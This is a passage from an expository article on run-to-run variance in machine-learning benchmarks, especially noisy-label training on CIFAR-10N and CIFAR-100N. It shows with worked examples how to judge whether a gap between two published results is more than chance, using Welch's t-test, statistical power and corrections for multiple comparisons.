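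A method can also change the size of the spread, so a baseline's standard deviation is a poor substitute for measuring the new method's own. Jordan found that removing augmentation gave 3.5 times as much variance as removing 80% of the training images, although both reduced average accuracy to about 87.5%. When the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, doubled from 0.5 to 1.0, the standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in true quality rose fivefold. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* reports that test-time augmentation, which combines a network's predictions for altered copies of each test image, reduces the variance in test accuracy.

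### When seeds do change the quality of a network

Jordan found two exceptions to the main result, one of which is unstable training. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-large 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the standard deviation in true quality was 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller BERT-base. Rerunning the training and keeping the best network is sensible in that case.

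The other exception is a test set that differs systematically from the training data. The true accuracy of the 1,000 ImageNet networks had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs, but 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of sketches of the same classes. On two other altered test sets, the standard deviation was about 0.18 points. Jordan does not know why this happens.

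Knopov and Shvai's small networks, with a standard deviation of 1.36 points, are a further case. Independent errors can never produce a standard deviation above 0.5 points on 10,000 test images, whatever the error rate and whether or not training is calibrated, because $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ is at most 0.25. The variation must therefore come mostly from real differences between the networks.

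The most extreme example concerns certified robustness rather than accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST. For 100 test images, they used a verification program to try to prove that no change to the pixels within a small, fixed limit could alter the network's answer. A network's certified robustness is the share of images for which this proof succeeds.

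The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, partly because training stopped as soon as test accuracy reached 99.4%. Their certified robustness averaged 54.3% at one size of input change, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Le and Cao also collected 11 papers that proposed ways to improve certified robustness. The largest gains in those papers ranged from 2 to 10 points, and no paper reported a confidence interval.

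With 100 images, independent outcomes can produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so nearly all of the 28.9 points must reflect real differences. Le and Cao's split-half test supports this, since networks with high certified robustness on the first 50 images also had it on the other 50, with correlations between 0.966 and 0.989.

On a second dataset, where the network had to detect frost in photographs of Mars's surface, the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. The lowest correlation came with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, only slightly more than independent outcomes could produce. Le and Cao doubt that Jordan's result extends to certified robustness. The MNIST figures strongly support their doubt, while the Mars figures suggest a mixture of luck and real differences.

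### Does the result hold with noisy labels?

There seems to be no study of noisy-label training as large as Picard's or Jordan's. The standard deviations in noisy-label papers often don't measure training randomness alone, because changing the seed may also change the wrong labels, as it does in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that label noise makes trained networks more variable, but its networks also differ in their training images and wrong labels.

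Wrong training labels may resemble Jordan's second exception, since the network learns from one distribution of labels and the test set uses another. This is only an inference. Jordan's experiments used unusual test images, whereas noisy-label benchmarks use the same kind of images for training and testing.

Three studies kept the wrong labels fixed and compared networks from different runs, but they measured agreement between networks rather than the spread of accuracy. In *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, Lei, He and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20% label noise, repeating each training ten times, and measured how often two runs gave different answers for the same image. This disagreement followed almost the same curve as the test error. Both fell, rose as the networks began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again.

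That pattern is roughly what calibration predicts, since a calibrated network's error rate equals the rate at which two runs disagree. If calibration holds approximately, label noise will increase the spread between seeds just by increasing the error rate. The small cross-entropy network's accuracy fell from 90.44% to 58.07% with 40% random label errors. With that drop, the upper limit on the standard deviation due to independent errors would rise from 0.22 to 0.46 points, even if the seeds did not differ in true quality.

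There are also reasons to expect real differences between runs. In *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022) trained groups of networks on noisy labels, including ten on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise. The networks in a group learned the correctly labelled images at about the same time but memorised the wrongly labelled ones at different times. When test accuracy dropped, the networks also agreed less on the training images. At any epoch during this drop, different runs will have memorised different wrong labels, and perhaps different numbers of them.

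The width of a network, which determines how many features it can compute in each layer, also affects how much results vary between runs. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, at several widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Networks just wide enough to fit nearly all the training labels divided the space of possible images into many small, irregular regions, which changed from run to run. Much wider networks, including the standard ResNet-18, gave more consistent results. Benchmarks that use standard-width networks may therefore avoid the worst instability.

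CIFAR-N is a more direct check because its labels are fixed. On the three Random label sets of CIFAR-10N, plain cross-entropy has standard deviations of 0.65, 1.79 and 0.61 points. All three exceed 0.5 points, the most that independent errors could produce even if the network had a 50% chance of classifying each test image correctly. Any one of these five-run figures could be too high by chance, but it is unlikely that all three are. The seed therefore probably affects how good a network plain training on noisy labels produces.

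Methods that resist memorisation may behave more like training on clean labels. ELR's standard deviation on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise was 0.08 points, even with a new noise realisation in each run. At its error rate of 8.84%, independent errors alone should produce a standard deviation between 0.09 and 0.21 points. With only five runs, 0.08 is compatible with no difference in true quality between runs.

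## What extra variation does label noise bring?

Label noise adds a second source of chance to a benchmark result. Accuracy depends on the training seed, and it may also depend on which images get wrong labels. Limited evidence suggests that on CIFAR-10 with moderate noise, the set of wrong labels affects accuracy less than how the network is trained.

### Same wrong labels or new ones?

A researcher who repeats an experiment can keep the wrong labels and change only the training seed, or draw new wrong labels as well. The spread between runs means something different in each case. Let $A$ be the accuracy of a run and $Z$ its noise realisation. The total variance then has two parts:

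$$\operatorname{Var}(A) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_Z\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid Z]\big)}_{\sigma_B^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\operatorname{Var}(A \mid Z)\big]}_{\sigma_W^2}$$

Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between noise realisations, which measures how much a method's average accuracy changes from one set of wrong labels to another. The variance within a realisation, $\sigma_W^2$, is the variance due to the seed alone, averaged over possible sets of wrong labels.

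Runs that share one set of labels can be used to estimate only $\sigma_W^2$. They can show that one method beats another on those labels, which is the natural claim for a public file such as CIFAR-10N Worst. A claim about "40% symmetric noise" in general needs new labels in each run. If the mean of $n$ runs on one label set is used to estimate the method's average under that kind of noise, its variance is $\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2/n$, and more seeds shrink only the second term. With new labels in every run, the variance is $(\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2)/n$, so both terms shrink.

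Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 points between seeds and 0.2 points between noise realisations. Five runs on one set of labels give a standard error of about 0.13 points, but the uncertainty about the method's average under that noise type is 0.24 points once the variation between noise realisations is included. A hundred runs on the same labels would reduce it only to 0.20, while five runs with a new noise realisation for each run would reduce it to 0.16.

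When only a few runs are possible, it is best to draw new noisy labels for each one, but the variation from the labels then can't be separated from the variation from the training seed. Measuring the two separately takes several noise realisations, with at least two seeds for each.

Some papers fall between these designs. In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, the run seed determines both the mislabelled images and their new classes under uniform noise, but only the new classes under the paper's other noise type. The auxiliary networks that help select training images keep the same seeds across runs, and the paper states that its deviations exclude this variation. *Step-E* uses the fixed labels of CIFAR-100N and describes its per-seed results as evidence of "robustness to random initialization". That wording fits the design, since the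 three runs don't measure how the method would perform with another annotator's mistakes.

### Three label sets for the same images

The three Random label sets of CIFAR-10N form a small natural experiment because they cover the same 50,000 images and have similar error rates, but the workers' answers differ. Wei and colleagues report that all three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images. Together, this figure and the error rates imply that at least two-thirds of the images with any wrong label have exactly one, so the sets mostly contain different mistakes.

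Wei and colleagues trained each method five times on each set. Even if the labels made no difference, the three means would differ a little because of the seeds. The last column estimates the size of that difference from the deviations within each set.

| Method | Random 1 | Random 2 | Random 3 | Standard deviation of the three means | Expected from seeds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.02 ± 0.65 | 86.46 ± 1.79 | 85.16 ± 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
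| Forward | 86.88 ± 0.50 | 86.14 ± 0.24 | 87.04 ± 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Peer Loss | 89.06 ± 0.11 | 88.76 ± 0.19 | 88.57 ± 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Co-teaching | 90.33 ± 0.13 | 90.30 ± 0.17 | 90.15 ± 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| ELR+ | 94.43 ± 0.41 | 94.20 ± 0.24 | 94.34 ± 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| DivideMix | 95.16 ± 0.19 | 95.23 ± 0.07 | 95.21 ± 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

DivideMix's means differ by at most 0.07 points between label sets, which is no more than variation between seeds would produce. Cross-entropy's means differ by up to 1.44 points. Its figures suggest a standard deviation between label sets of about 0.6 points, but variation between seeds alone would spread the means this far about one time in seven.

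The error rates don't explain cross-entropy's high score on Random 2, which has slightly more wrong labels than the other two Random sets. Judging by the difference between the Aggregate and Random sets, the extra errors should lower accuracy by about a quarter of a point compared with Random 1. A single lucky run is a plausible explanation. Four runs at about 85.7% and a fifth at 89.7% would match the published mean and deviation, but Wei and colleagues don't report single-run results that could confirm this.

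A repeat of the benchmark also suggests that Random 2 isn't an easier set. Hudovernik, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Noisy Labels [Re]visited*, retrained the methods with their own settings. In the results in their code repository, Vovk's *Reproduction of "Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited"*, cross-entropy scores 90.20 ± 0.04, 90.12 ± 0.13 and 90.08 ± 0.05 on the three sets, a range of 0.12 points, down from 1.44.

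The results for Forward and Peer Loss are harder to interpret. Forward corrects the training objective with an estimate of the transition matrix, and Peer Loss penalises agreement with randomly chosen labels. Both vary more between label sets than the variation between seeds would suggest. However, Wei and colleagues used one fixed pre-trained network for all methods that need one, probably including these two. If each label set had its own network, all five runs on a set would have shared that network's effects, and the differences between sets could come from the networks as easily as from the labels.

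The label set can change which method seems better. Forward beats cross-entropy by 1.86 points on Random 1 and 1.88 on Random 3, but trails it by 0.32 on Random 2. One or two unusual cross-entropy runs probably caused the reversal on Random 2.

Three label sets are too few to measure $\sigma_B$ well. About 18% of their labels are wrong, and the effect could be larger at 80% noise, where few correct labels remain in each class, or on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images per class.

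### Why do some methods vary more?

One likely cause of the extra variation is that models memorise wrong labels late in training. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, a pre-trained image network trained for two epochs on the Worst labels of CIFAR-10N disagreed with 39.5% of the training labels, almost exactly the share that was wrong. After 40 epochs it disagreed with only 0.6%. Runs memorise wrong labels at different times, so if they are tested partway through this process, some will have memorised more than others.

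Wei and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. They compared human labels with synthetic ones that had the same average transition matrix, and found that networks memorised the human mistakes more easily. On the Worst labels, cross-entropy scored 77.69 ± 1.55 with human labels and 86.69 ± 0.16 with synthetic ones. At the same noise rate, the deviation was almost ten times as large with human labels. On CIFAR-100, however, the deviation was larger with synthetic labels (± 1.26) than with human ones (± 0.66), so memorisation can't fully explain the variation.

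The training settings also matter. When Hudovernik and colleagues repeated the experiment, cross-entropy scored 83.91 ± 0.08 on the Worst labels, six points higher and with a very small deviation. Label noise therefore does not always cause large differences between seeds, even for plain cross-entropy. Perhaps their networks had memorised fewer wrong labels by the time of testing.

A second possible cause is that some methods train on their own mistakes. Many replace a suspicious label with the network's guess. If the guess is wrong, further training makes the network more confident in it, a problem known as confirmation bias. *Is Your Noise Correction Noisy* (2023) tries to prevent this by filtering out corrections that are probably wrong. In principle, such feedback could turn a small difference between runs early in training into a large one at the end.

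The published deviations don't show that this happens often. Co-teaching and DivideMix both select images based on their own networks' outputs, yet their deviations on the Random sets are between 0.07 and 0.19 points, well below cross-entropy's. Each method trains two networks that select images for each other, which may stop one network's mistakes from growing. But DivideMix's deviation is 0.71 points on the Aggregate labels, the cleanest of the five sets, so its stability isn't guaranteed.

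The third possibility is that a run occasionally fails. ELR+ scored 91.09 ± 1.60 on the Worst labels, while its standard deviations on the other CIFAR-10N sets were between 0.10 and 0.41. If four of five runs agree and the fifth is $d$ points lower, the standard deviation is $d/\sqrt{5}$ and the mean falls by $d/5$. With a standard deviation of 1.60, one run would have scored about 88.2% and the others 91.8%. Vovk lists ELR+ at 91.75 ± 0.06 on the same labels, very close to the 91.8% that the four good runs would have scored.

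That match is suggestive, but five moderately scattered runs could have the same mean and deviation. A single failed run also doesn't explain ELR+'s result on the synthetic version of the Worst labels, 87.38 ± 2.66. Even without one very bad run, the average would be only about 88.6%, so the method must have had a more general problem with those labels or settings. The individual scores from the original runs would show which explanation is right. The logs in Vovk's repository are from the repeat, so they don't include those scores.

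### How large are the other sources of variation?

The most thorough comparison of sources of variance, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021), used datasets without added label noise. It covered five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images, outlining objects in photographs, two language tasks, and predicting how strongly small protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. The variance experiments took about eight years of GPU time.

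The team varied one source of randomness at a time, including initial weights, data order, augmentation and the choice of data, using 200 seeds for each. To vary the data, they sampled a new training set with replacement and tested on examples left out of it. For CIFAR-10, they first pooled the official training and test images. They also did 200 runs with every seed fixed to measure variation from the computation itself.

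Resampling the data caused the most variance. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as data order. Half the variance corresponds to 71% of the standard deviation, so initial weights still mattered. The separate variances don't add up to the total because the sources interact.

The team then measured the effect of tuning, the search for good settings such as the learning rate. They repeated each of three automatic search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search. On average, the choice of settings caused as much variance as the initial weights. Most noisy-label papers that report a deviation tune once and then change only the seed, so their deviations don't include the variance from tuning.

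A new noise realisation and resampled data both change what the network learns from, but Bouthillier and colleagues also changed the test images when they resampled. They found that the limited size of the test set explains the resampling variance well. Noisy-label benchmarks keep the same test images, so this experiment doesn't estimate how much variation new wrong labels add.

Their mathematics does carry over. Runs that share something fixed have correlated scores, and the mean of $k$ such runs has variance

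$$\frac{v}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\, v,$$

where $v$ is the variance of one run and $\rho$ is the average correlation between runs. As $k$ grows, this approaches $\rho v$ instead of zero. When the shared element is a set of wrong labels, $\rho$ is $\sigma_B^2/(\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2)$, or 0.31 in the example with deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 points.

Bouthillier and colleagues found that when they tuned once and then changed only the initial weights, even 100 runs were at best as precise as two complete repeats with new tuning. When they changed everything except the tuning, 100 runs were as precise as between two and 100 complete repeats, depending on the task. Those 100 runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 complete repeats. The practical lesson for noisy-label papers is to redraw the wrong labels whenever the seed changes, which adds almost no computing time.

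The team also compared the variation with improvements listed on Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results. The two were similar in size, and some published improvements were too small to distinguish from noise. The average improvement was about two standard deviations of a single run.

### How often does one method beat the other?

Instead of comparing only averages, Bouthillier and colleagues propose asking how often method A would beat method B if each ran once. They estimate this probability, $P(A>B)$, from pairs of runs:

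$$P(A>B) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[A_i > B_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 when A wins pair $i$ and 0 otherwise. Two equally good methods have a probability of 0.5. The team recommends 0.75 as the threshold for a meaningful improvement, because it separated random variation from published gains well in all five tasks.

To apply the criterion, a researcher resamples the pairs many times to get a confidence interval for $P(A>B)$. A counts as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. This is more lenient than it sounds, because A can pass with an estimate below 0.75. For example, if A wins 21 of 29 pairs (72%), the interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.9, so A passes.

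If both methods have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 0.95 standard deviations. That gap is 0.14 points for the standard deviation of 0.15 that Jordan measured on clean CIFAR-10, but 0.62 points for cross-entropy's standard deviation of 0.65 on Random 1. The threshold measures improvement relative to run-to-run variation, so a tiny gain can pass if both methods are very stable, even if it has no practical value.

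Bouthillier and colleagues simulated how often different rules reach the wrong conclusion. The rules for averages and for $P(A>B)$ had 50 runs per method.

| Rule | Finds an improvement where none exists | Misses a meaningful improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Require a gap between averages as large as the typical published gain | under 5% | about 90% |
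| Estimate $P(A>B)$ and apply the criterion | about 5% | about 30% |

The rule for averages misses so many meaningful differences because its threshold stays at two standard deviations regardless of the number of runs, while a gap of about one standard deviation already counts as meaningful in the simulation. A t-test adjusts its threshold to the spread and the number of runs, which the team notes would reduce the misses.

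The criterion's main drawback is the number of runs it requires. For error rates of 5% in both directions, its formula requires 29 runs of each method when the true probability is 0.75, and more than 700 when it is below 0.55. By the same formula, even a method that always wins would need eight pairs of runs, more than the usual three or five.

### Giving every method the same wrong labels

Experiments can be made more precise by pairing the runs. For each repeat, the researcher draws one noise realisation, trains every method on it and records the differences in accuracy. If a set of wrong labels is unusually harmful, it lowers all the scores, and much of its effect disappears from the differences. In general,

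$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B),$$

so pairing helps when the two methods' scores tend to rise and fall together. It doesn't remove the effect of labels that harm one method more than the other.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend using the same seeds for both methods in each pair and different seeds for different pairs, and they advise, "In doubt, it is better to pair." Sharing wrong labels is probably more useful than sharing training seeds, because both methods then train on the same labels from start to finish. It only requires the researcher to control the noise seed.

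Koyun (2026), in *Moment-Guided Optimizers for Noisy Deep Learning*, used this design to compare a new optimiser, MGO-SC, with AdamW, the common optimiser it modifies. An optimiser is the rule that turns training errors into weight updates. MGO-SC makes larger updates to weights whose errors keep pointing in the same direction and smaller updates to the rest. In each repeat, both optimisers received the same wrong labels, data order and augmentation, all of which changed between repeats.

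The main test used CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and eight seeds. Koyun drew the replacement labels from all ten classes, so only about 36% of the labels were wrong. MGO-SC scored 74.97 ± 0.29 and AdamW 73.49 ± 0.54. The average difference was 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 2.0. The Wilcoxon p-value of 0.0078 means that MGO-SC won all eight pairs. Ordinary Adam and SGD both scored higher than MGO-SC, as Koyun acknowledges.

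The advantage over AdamW is convincing, but pairing doesn't seem to have helped much in showing it. The paired interval around the difference is ± 0.5 points, and the two deviations would imply about ± 0.46 if the runs had been independent. The two optimisers' scores therefore can't have risen and fallen together much. This is only one comparison with eight pairs, but it fits the Random label sets, where the particular wrong labels also had little visible effect.

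The paper also shows why results for each run are useful. Its main table lists AdamW at 73.61 ± 0.20, while a second table gives 73.49 ± 0.54 for what should be the same eight runs. The captions don't explain the difference. One entry may include only some of the runs, or Koyun may have trained the networks again. The conclusion is the same with either figure, but the deviation in the second table is almost three times that in the main table. Koyun has published the raw logs, so readers can check.

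With 40% asymmetric noise and five seeds, MGO-SC scored 74.40 ± 0.51 and AdamW scored 73.70 ± 0.86. Pairing may have helped here, since Koyun's interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 1.4 points, while an interval calculated from the two deviations alone would include zero. However, Koyun calculated the interval by resampling only five differences, and resampling so few values tends to produce intervals that are too narrow.

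## When is a gap between two table entries more than chance?

Two equally good methods almost never get identical averages over five runs, so nearly every table has a winner. A statistical test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the printed one. Most noisy-label papers don't publish the accuracy of each run, but a mean, a standard deviation and a run count for each method are enough for Welch's t-test, which a reader can do with a calculator and a table of t-values.

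### Welch's test from published numbers

The test divides the gap between two means by the standard error of that gap:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}}}$$

How large $t$ has to be depends on the degrees of freedom, which Welch's test estimates from the same numbers:

$$\nu \approx \frac{\left(\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_1^2/n_1)^2}{n_1-1}+\dfrac{(s_2^2/n_2)^2}{n_2-1}}$$

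With five runs per method, $\nu$ is 8 if both methods vary equally, and it falls towards 4 if one method accounts for nearly all the spread. The gap is significant at the usual 5% level if $t$ exceeds 2.31 with 8 degrees of freedom, or 2.78 with 4. Software converts $t$ into a p-value, the probability that two equally good methods would produce a $t$ at least this far from zero.

Wei and colleagues compared 14 methods on CIFAR-N, with five runs per entry. On the Worst labels, DivideMix scored 92.56 ± 0.42 and PES scored 92.68 ± 0.22. Dividing each squared deviation by five, adding the results and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.212 for the gap between them. The gap of 0.12 points is only 0.57 standard errors, far short of the 2.45 needed with 6 degrees of freedom.

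The second comparison is also on the Worst labels. ELR+ scored 91.09 ± 1.60, and CORES*, which filters out images whose labels look wrong, scored 91.66 ± 0.09. The third is on CIFAR-100N, where DivideMix scored 71.13 ± 0.48 and PES 70.36 ± 0.33.

| Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap | $t$ | $\nu$ | p-value | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PES over DivideMix, Worst | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 6.0 | 0.59 | −0.40 to 0.64 |
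| CORES* over ELR+, Worst | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.47 | −1.4 to 2.6 |
| DivideMix over PES, CIFAR-100N | 0.77 | 0.26 | 2.96 | 7.1 | 0.02 | 0.16 to 1.38 |

Only the third gap passes. The second is almost as large, but ELR+'s results varied so much between runs that chance could easily explain it. Wei and colleagues bold the top three methods in each column, so this gap determines which method gets the last bold entry on the Worst labels.

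The calculation assumes that the "±" is a standard deviation with divisor $n-1$. Wei and colleagues call it a standard deviation but don't give the divisor. With divisor $n$, the third $t$ would fall from 2.96 to 2.64, which still passes. If a table prints standard errors instead, they go into the formula without division by the number of runs. With the same entries, $t$ would then be only 1.32, and the gap would fail. If a table doesn't define its "±", it can therefore be impossible to tell whether a gap passes the test.

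Student's t-test, the older version, assumes that both methods have the same true spread. With equal run counts it gives the same $t$ as Welch's test, but it always uses 8 degrees of freedom for two sets of five runs. On the Random 3 labels, for example, Peer Loss scored 88.57 ± 0.09 and T-Revision, which adjusts its estimate of the transition matrix during training, scored 87.79 ± 0.67. The $t$ is 2.58, which passes Student's test with a p-value of 0.03 but fails Welch's with 0.06. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from T-Revision's five runs, so 8 degrees of freedom is too many.

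### Why overlapping "±" ranges are a poor guide

Many readers only check whether the two "±" ranges overlap, which can give a different answer from the test. On CIFAR-100N, the gap between DivideMix and PES passes the test even though their ranges overlap, with DivideMix's starting at 70.65 and PES's ending at 70.69. On Random 3, T-Revision's range ends at 88.46, just below the start of Peer Loss's at 88.48, but the gap fails the test.

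Standard deviations describe the spread of single runs, so the ranges do not depend on how many runs went into each mean. If both methods have the same standard deviation $s$, their ranges separate at a gap of $2s$ regardless of the number of runs. The gap needed to pass Welch's test shrinks as runs are added, from about $2.3s$ with three runs per method to $1.5s$ with five and $0.9s$ with ten. Requiring separate ranges is therefore too lenient with three runs per method and too strict with five or more.

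Ranges of one standard error are misleading in the other direction. With five runs per method and equal spreads, the ranges stop overlapping at a gap of two standard errors, but the test requires 3.3. The ranges of two equally good methods would fail to overlap about one time in five. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives a rule of thumb that two means differ at the 5% level if they are about three standard errors apart, but this applies only with at least ten measurements each. With three runs each, the means must be 3.9 standard errors apart.

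If two 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, as *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on health surveys, explains. But means can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. With five runs and equal spreads, the intervals stop overlapping only when the p-value falls to about 0.004. In simulations of species diversity, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that checking 84% intervals for overlap came closest to a 5% test. It is simpler to calculate one interval for the gap itself, as in the table above, and see whether it includes zero.

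### How many runs does a small gap need?

A true gap must be larger than the passing threshold for an experiment to detect it reliably. If the true gap equals the threshold, the measured gap will fall below it by chance about half the time. The probability that a real gap passes is called the test's power, and researchers often aim for 80%. The table below assumes normally distributed accuracies with the same standard deviation $s$ for both methods.

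| Runs per method | Smallest measured gap that passes at 5% | True gap that passes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3$s$ | 3.1$s$ |
| 5 | 1.5$s$ | 2.0$s$ |
| 10 | 0.9$s$ | 1.3$s$ |
| 17 | 0.7$s$ | 1.0$s$ |
| 64 | 0.35$s$ | 0.5$s$ |

For a true gap of $d$ standard deviations, the number of runs per method is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} + 1 .$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the extra run roughly corrects for having to estimate the spread. Detecting a true gap of one standard deviation takes 17 runs of each method, and detecting half a deviation takes 64. If $s$ is 0.2 points, those gaps are 0.2 and 0.1 points. *DivideMix* reports 5.2 hours per run, so 64 runs would occupy one graphics processor for about two weeks.

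Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used simulations to measure statistical power for reinforcement learning, where results also vary strongly between seeds. With normally distributed scores, Welch's test detected a gap of one standard deviation in 27% of experiments with five runs, 55% with ten and 86% with 20. It detected a gap of half a standard deviation in only 9% of experiments with five runs and 69% with 50. With three runs, it missed even a gap of two standard deviations more than half the time.

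Low power also makes published gaps too large. Suppose a method is truly better by half a standard deviation, and a researcher tests it with five runs. The measured gap usually has to reach about $1.5s$ to pass a significance test, so the experiments that pass tend to overstate the improvement by a factor of two or more. If researchers mostly publish results that pass, the literature will contain many exaggerated gains.

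Planning the number of runs requires an estimate of $s$, but with five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true deviation $\sigma$ extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the reported $s$. If accuracies are normally distributed, $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution and lies between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95% of five-run experiments. Solving for $\sigma$ gives the limits $s\sqrt{4/11.14}$ and $s\sqrt{4/0.484}$.

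If the reported standard deviation is 0.2 points, the true value could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.57. The number of runs needed to detect a gap grows with the square of the standard deviation, so detecting a gap of 0.2 points could take anywhere from about 7 to about 130 runs per method.

Small samples also underestimate the standard deviation more often than they overestimate it. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, found that estimates from five runs are about 6% too low on average, and that an estimate 40% too low is not unusual. In their example, a one-sided test for a gap of 0.9 standard deviations, a 40% underestimate would lead a researcher to plan seven runs when 17 are needed. They recommend using at least 20 runs to estimate the standard deviation, and then more runs than the calculation prescribes.

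### Fourteen methods make 91 pairs

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in, on average, one of 20 comparisons between equally good methods. Colas and colleagues produced a false alarm by comparing a reinforcement-learning algorithm with itself on a simulated running task. With five seeds in each group, Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031.

A benchmark table allows many comparisons, so some gaps can pass a 5% significance test by chance. Fourteen methods form 14 × 13 / 2, or 91, pairs. If all the methods were equally good, an average of 4.55 pairs in each column would pass. Wei and colleagues' longer table has 21 methods, which form 210 pairs, so an average of 10.5 would pass.

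These false alarms tend to come in groups, because one unusually high mean produces a large gap with many other methods. The best and worst of 14 equally good methods differ by 3.4 standard errors on average, slightly more than the 3.3 needed to pass the test with five runs. The highest mean would be 1.7 standard errors above the true average, or 0.15 points if $s$ is 0.2, so picking the top entry after seeing the results favours a lucky method.

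The simplest way to account for multiple comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons. For 91 pairs, the p-value must be below 0.00055. If both methods have five runs and the same standard deviation $s$, the smallest gap that passes grows from $1.5s$ to $3.5s$. DivideMix's lead over PES on CIFAR-100N has a p-value of 0.02, so it no longer passes. Its lead over ELR+ (71.13 ± 0.48 against 66.72 ± 0.07) still passes, with a $t$ of about 20.

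Correcting for all 91 pairs is too strict for someone who planned only a few comparisons. A paper that compares one new method with 13 existing ones makes 13 comparisons per column, which requires a p-value below 0.0038. A reader who cared only about DivideMix and PES from the start would make one comparison in each of the six noisy-label columns, which requires a p-value below 0.0083. The CIFAR-100N result still misses that threshold. It is some evidence for DivideMix, but much weaker than a single planned test with the same p-value.

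Few noisy-label papers appear to test their results for statistical significance. Englesson and Azizpour do, and so do Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) in *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* They trained networks with extra information about the annotators, such as how long each label took, which was available only during training. For each method, their main table bolds the kind of extra information that gave the highest accuracy only if its lead has a p-value below 0.05. The caption doesn't name the test or mention a correction for multiple comparisons. Englesson and Azizpour's table also involves many comparisons, since testing the best of eight training objectives against the other seven in each of 14 settings takes 98 tests.

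### Do wins in several columns add up?

Papers often support a small lead by pointing out that it recurs across many columns. This is a reasonable argument against seed luck when each column comes from separate training runs, because a method that leads by 0.2 points in ten such columns is unlikely to have had lucky seeds in all of them.

CORES* and ELR+ are a useful test case. CORES* has the higher mean in all five noisy columns of CIFAR-10N:

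| Label set | CORES* | ELR+ | Gap (points) | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | 95.25 ± 0.09 | 94.83 ± 0.10 | 0.42 | 7.0 |
| Random 1 | 94.45 ± 0.14 | 94.43 ± 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Random 2 | 94.88 ± 0.31 | 94.20 ± 0.24 | 0.68 | 3.9 |
| Random 3 | 94.74 ± 0.03 | 94.34 ± 0.22 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Worst | 91.66 ± 0.09 | 91.09 ± 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.8 |

Counting only wins gives a sign test, which has the same limit as the Wilcoxon test with five pairs. Even winning all five independent columns gives a p-value of 0.0625, which is above the 5% threshold. The count also gives the 0.02-point win on Random 1 the same weight as the 0.68-point win on Random 2.

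Averaging the five gaps uses more of the information and gives CORES* a mean lead over ELR+ of 0.42 points. If the runs in different columns are independent, the standard error of this mean is the square root of the sum of the five squared standard errors, divided by five, or 0.15 points. The resulting $t$ of 2.7, with about 5 degrees of freedom, is just significant at the 5% level. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from ELR+'s results on the Worst labels. Without that column, the mean lead is 0.38 points with a standard error of 0.07, so CORES*'s lead on the four cleaner label sets is unlikely to be due to luck with the seeds.

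But the columns have much more in common than their runs do. Most training images have the same label in every set, because all three workers agreed on the label. Every column also uses the same 10,000 test images, so a method that happens to suit those images will score higher in every column.

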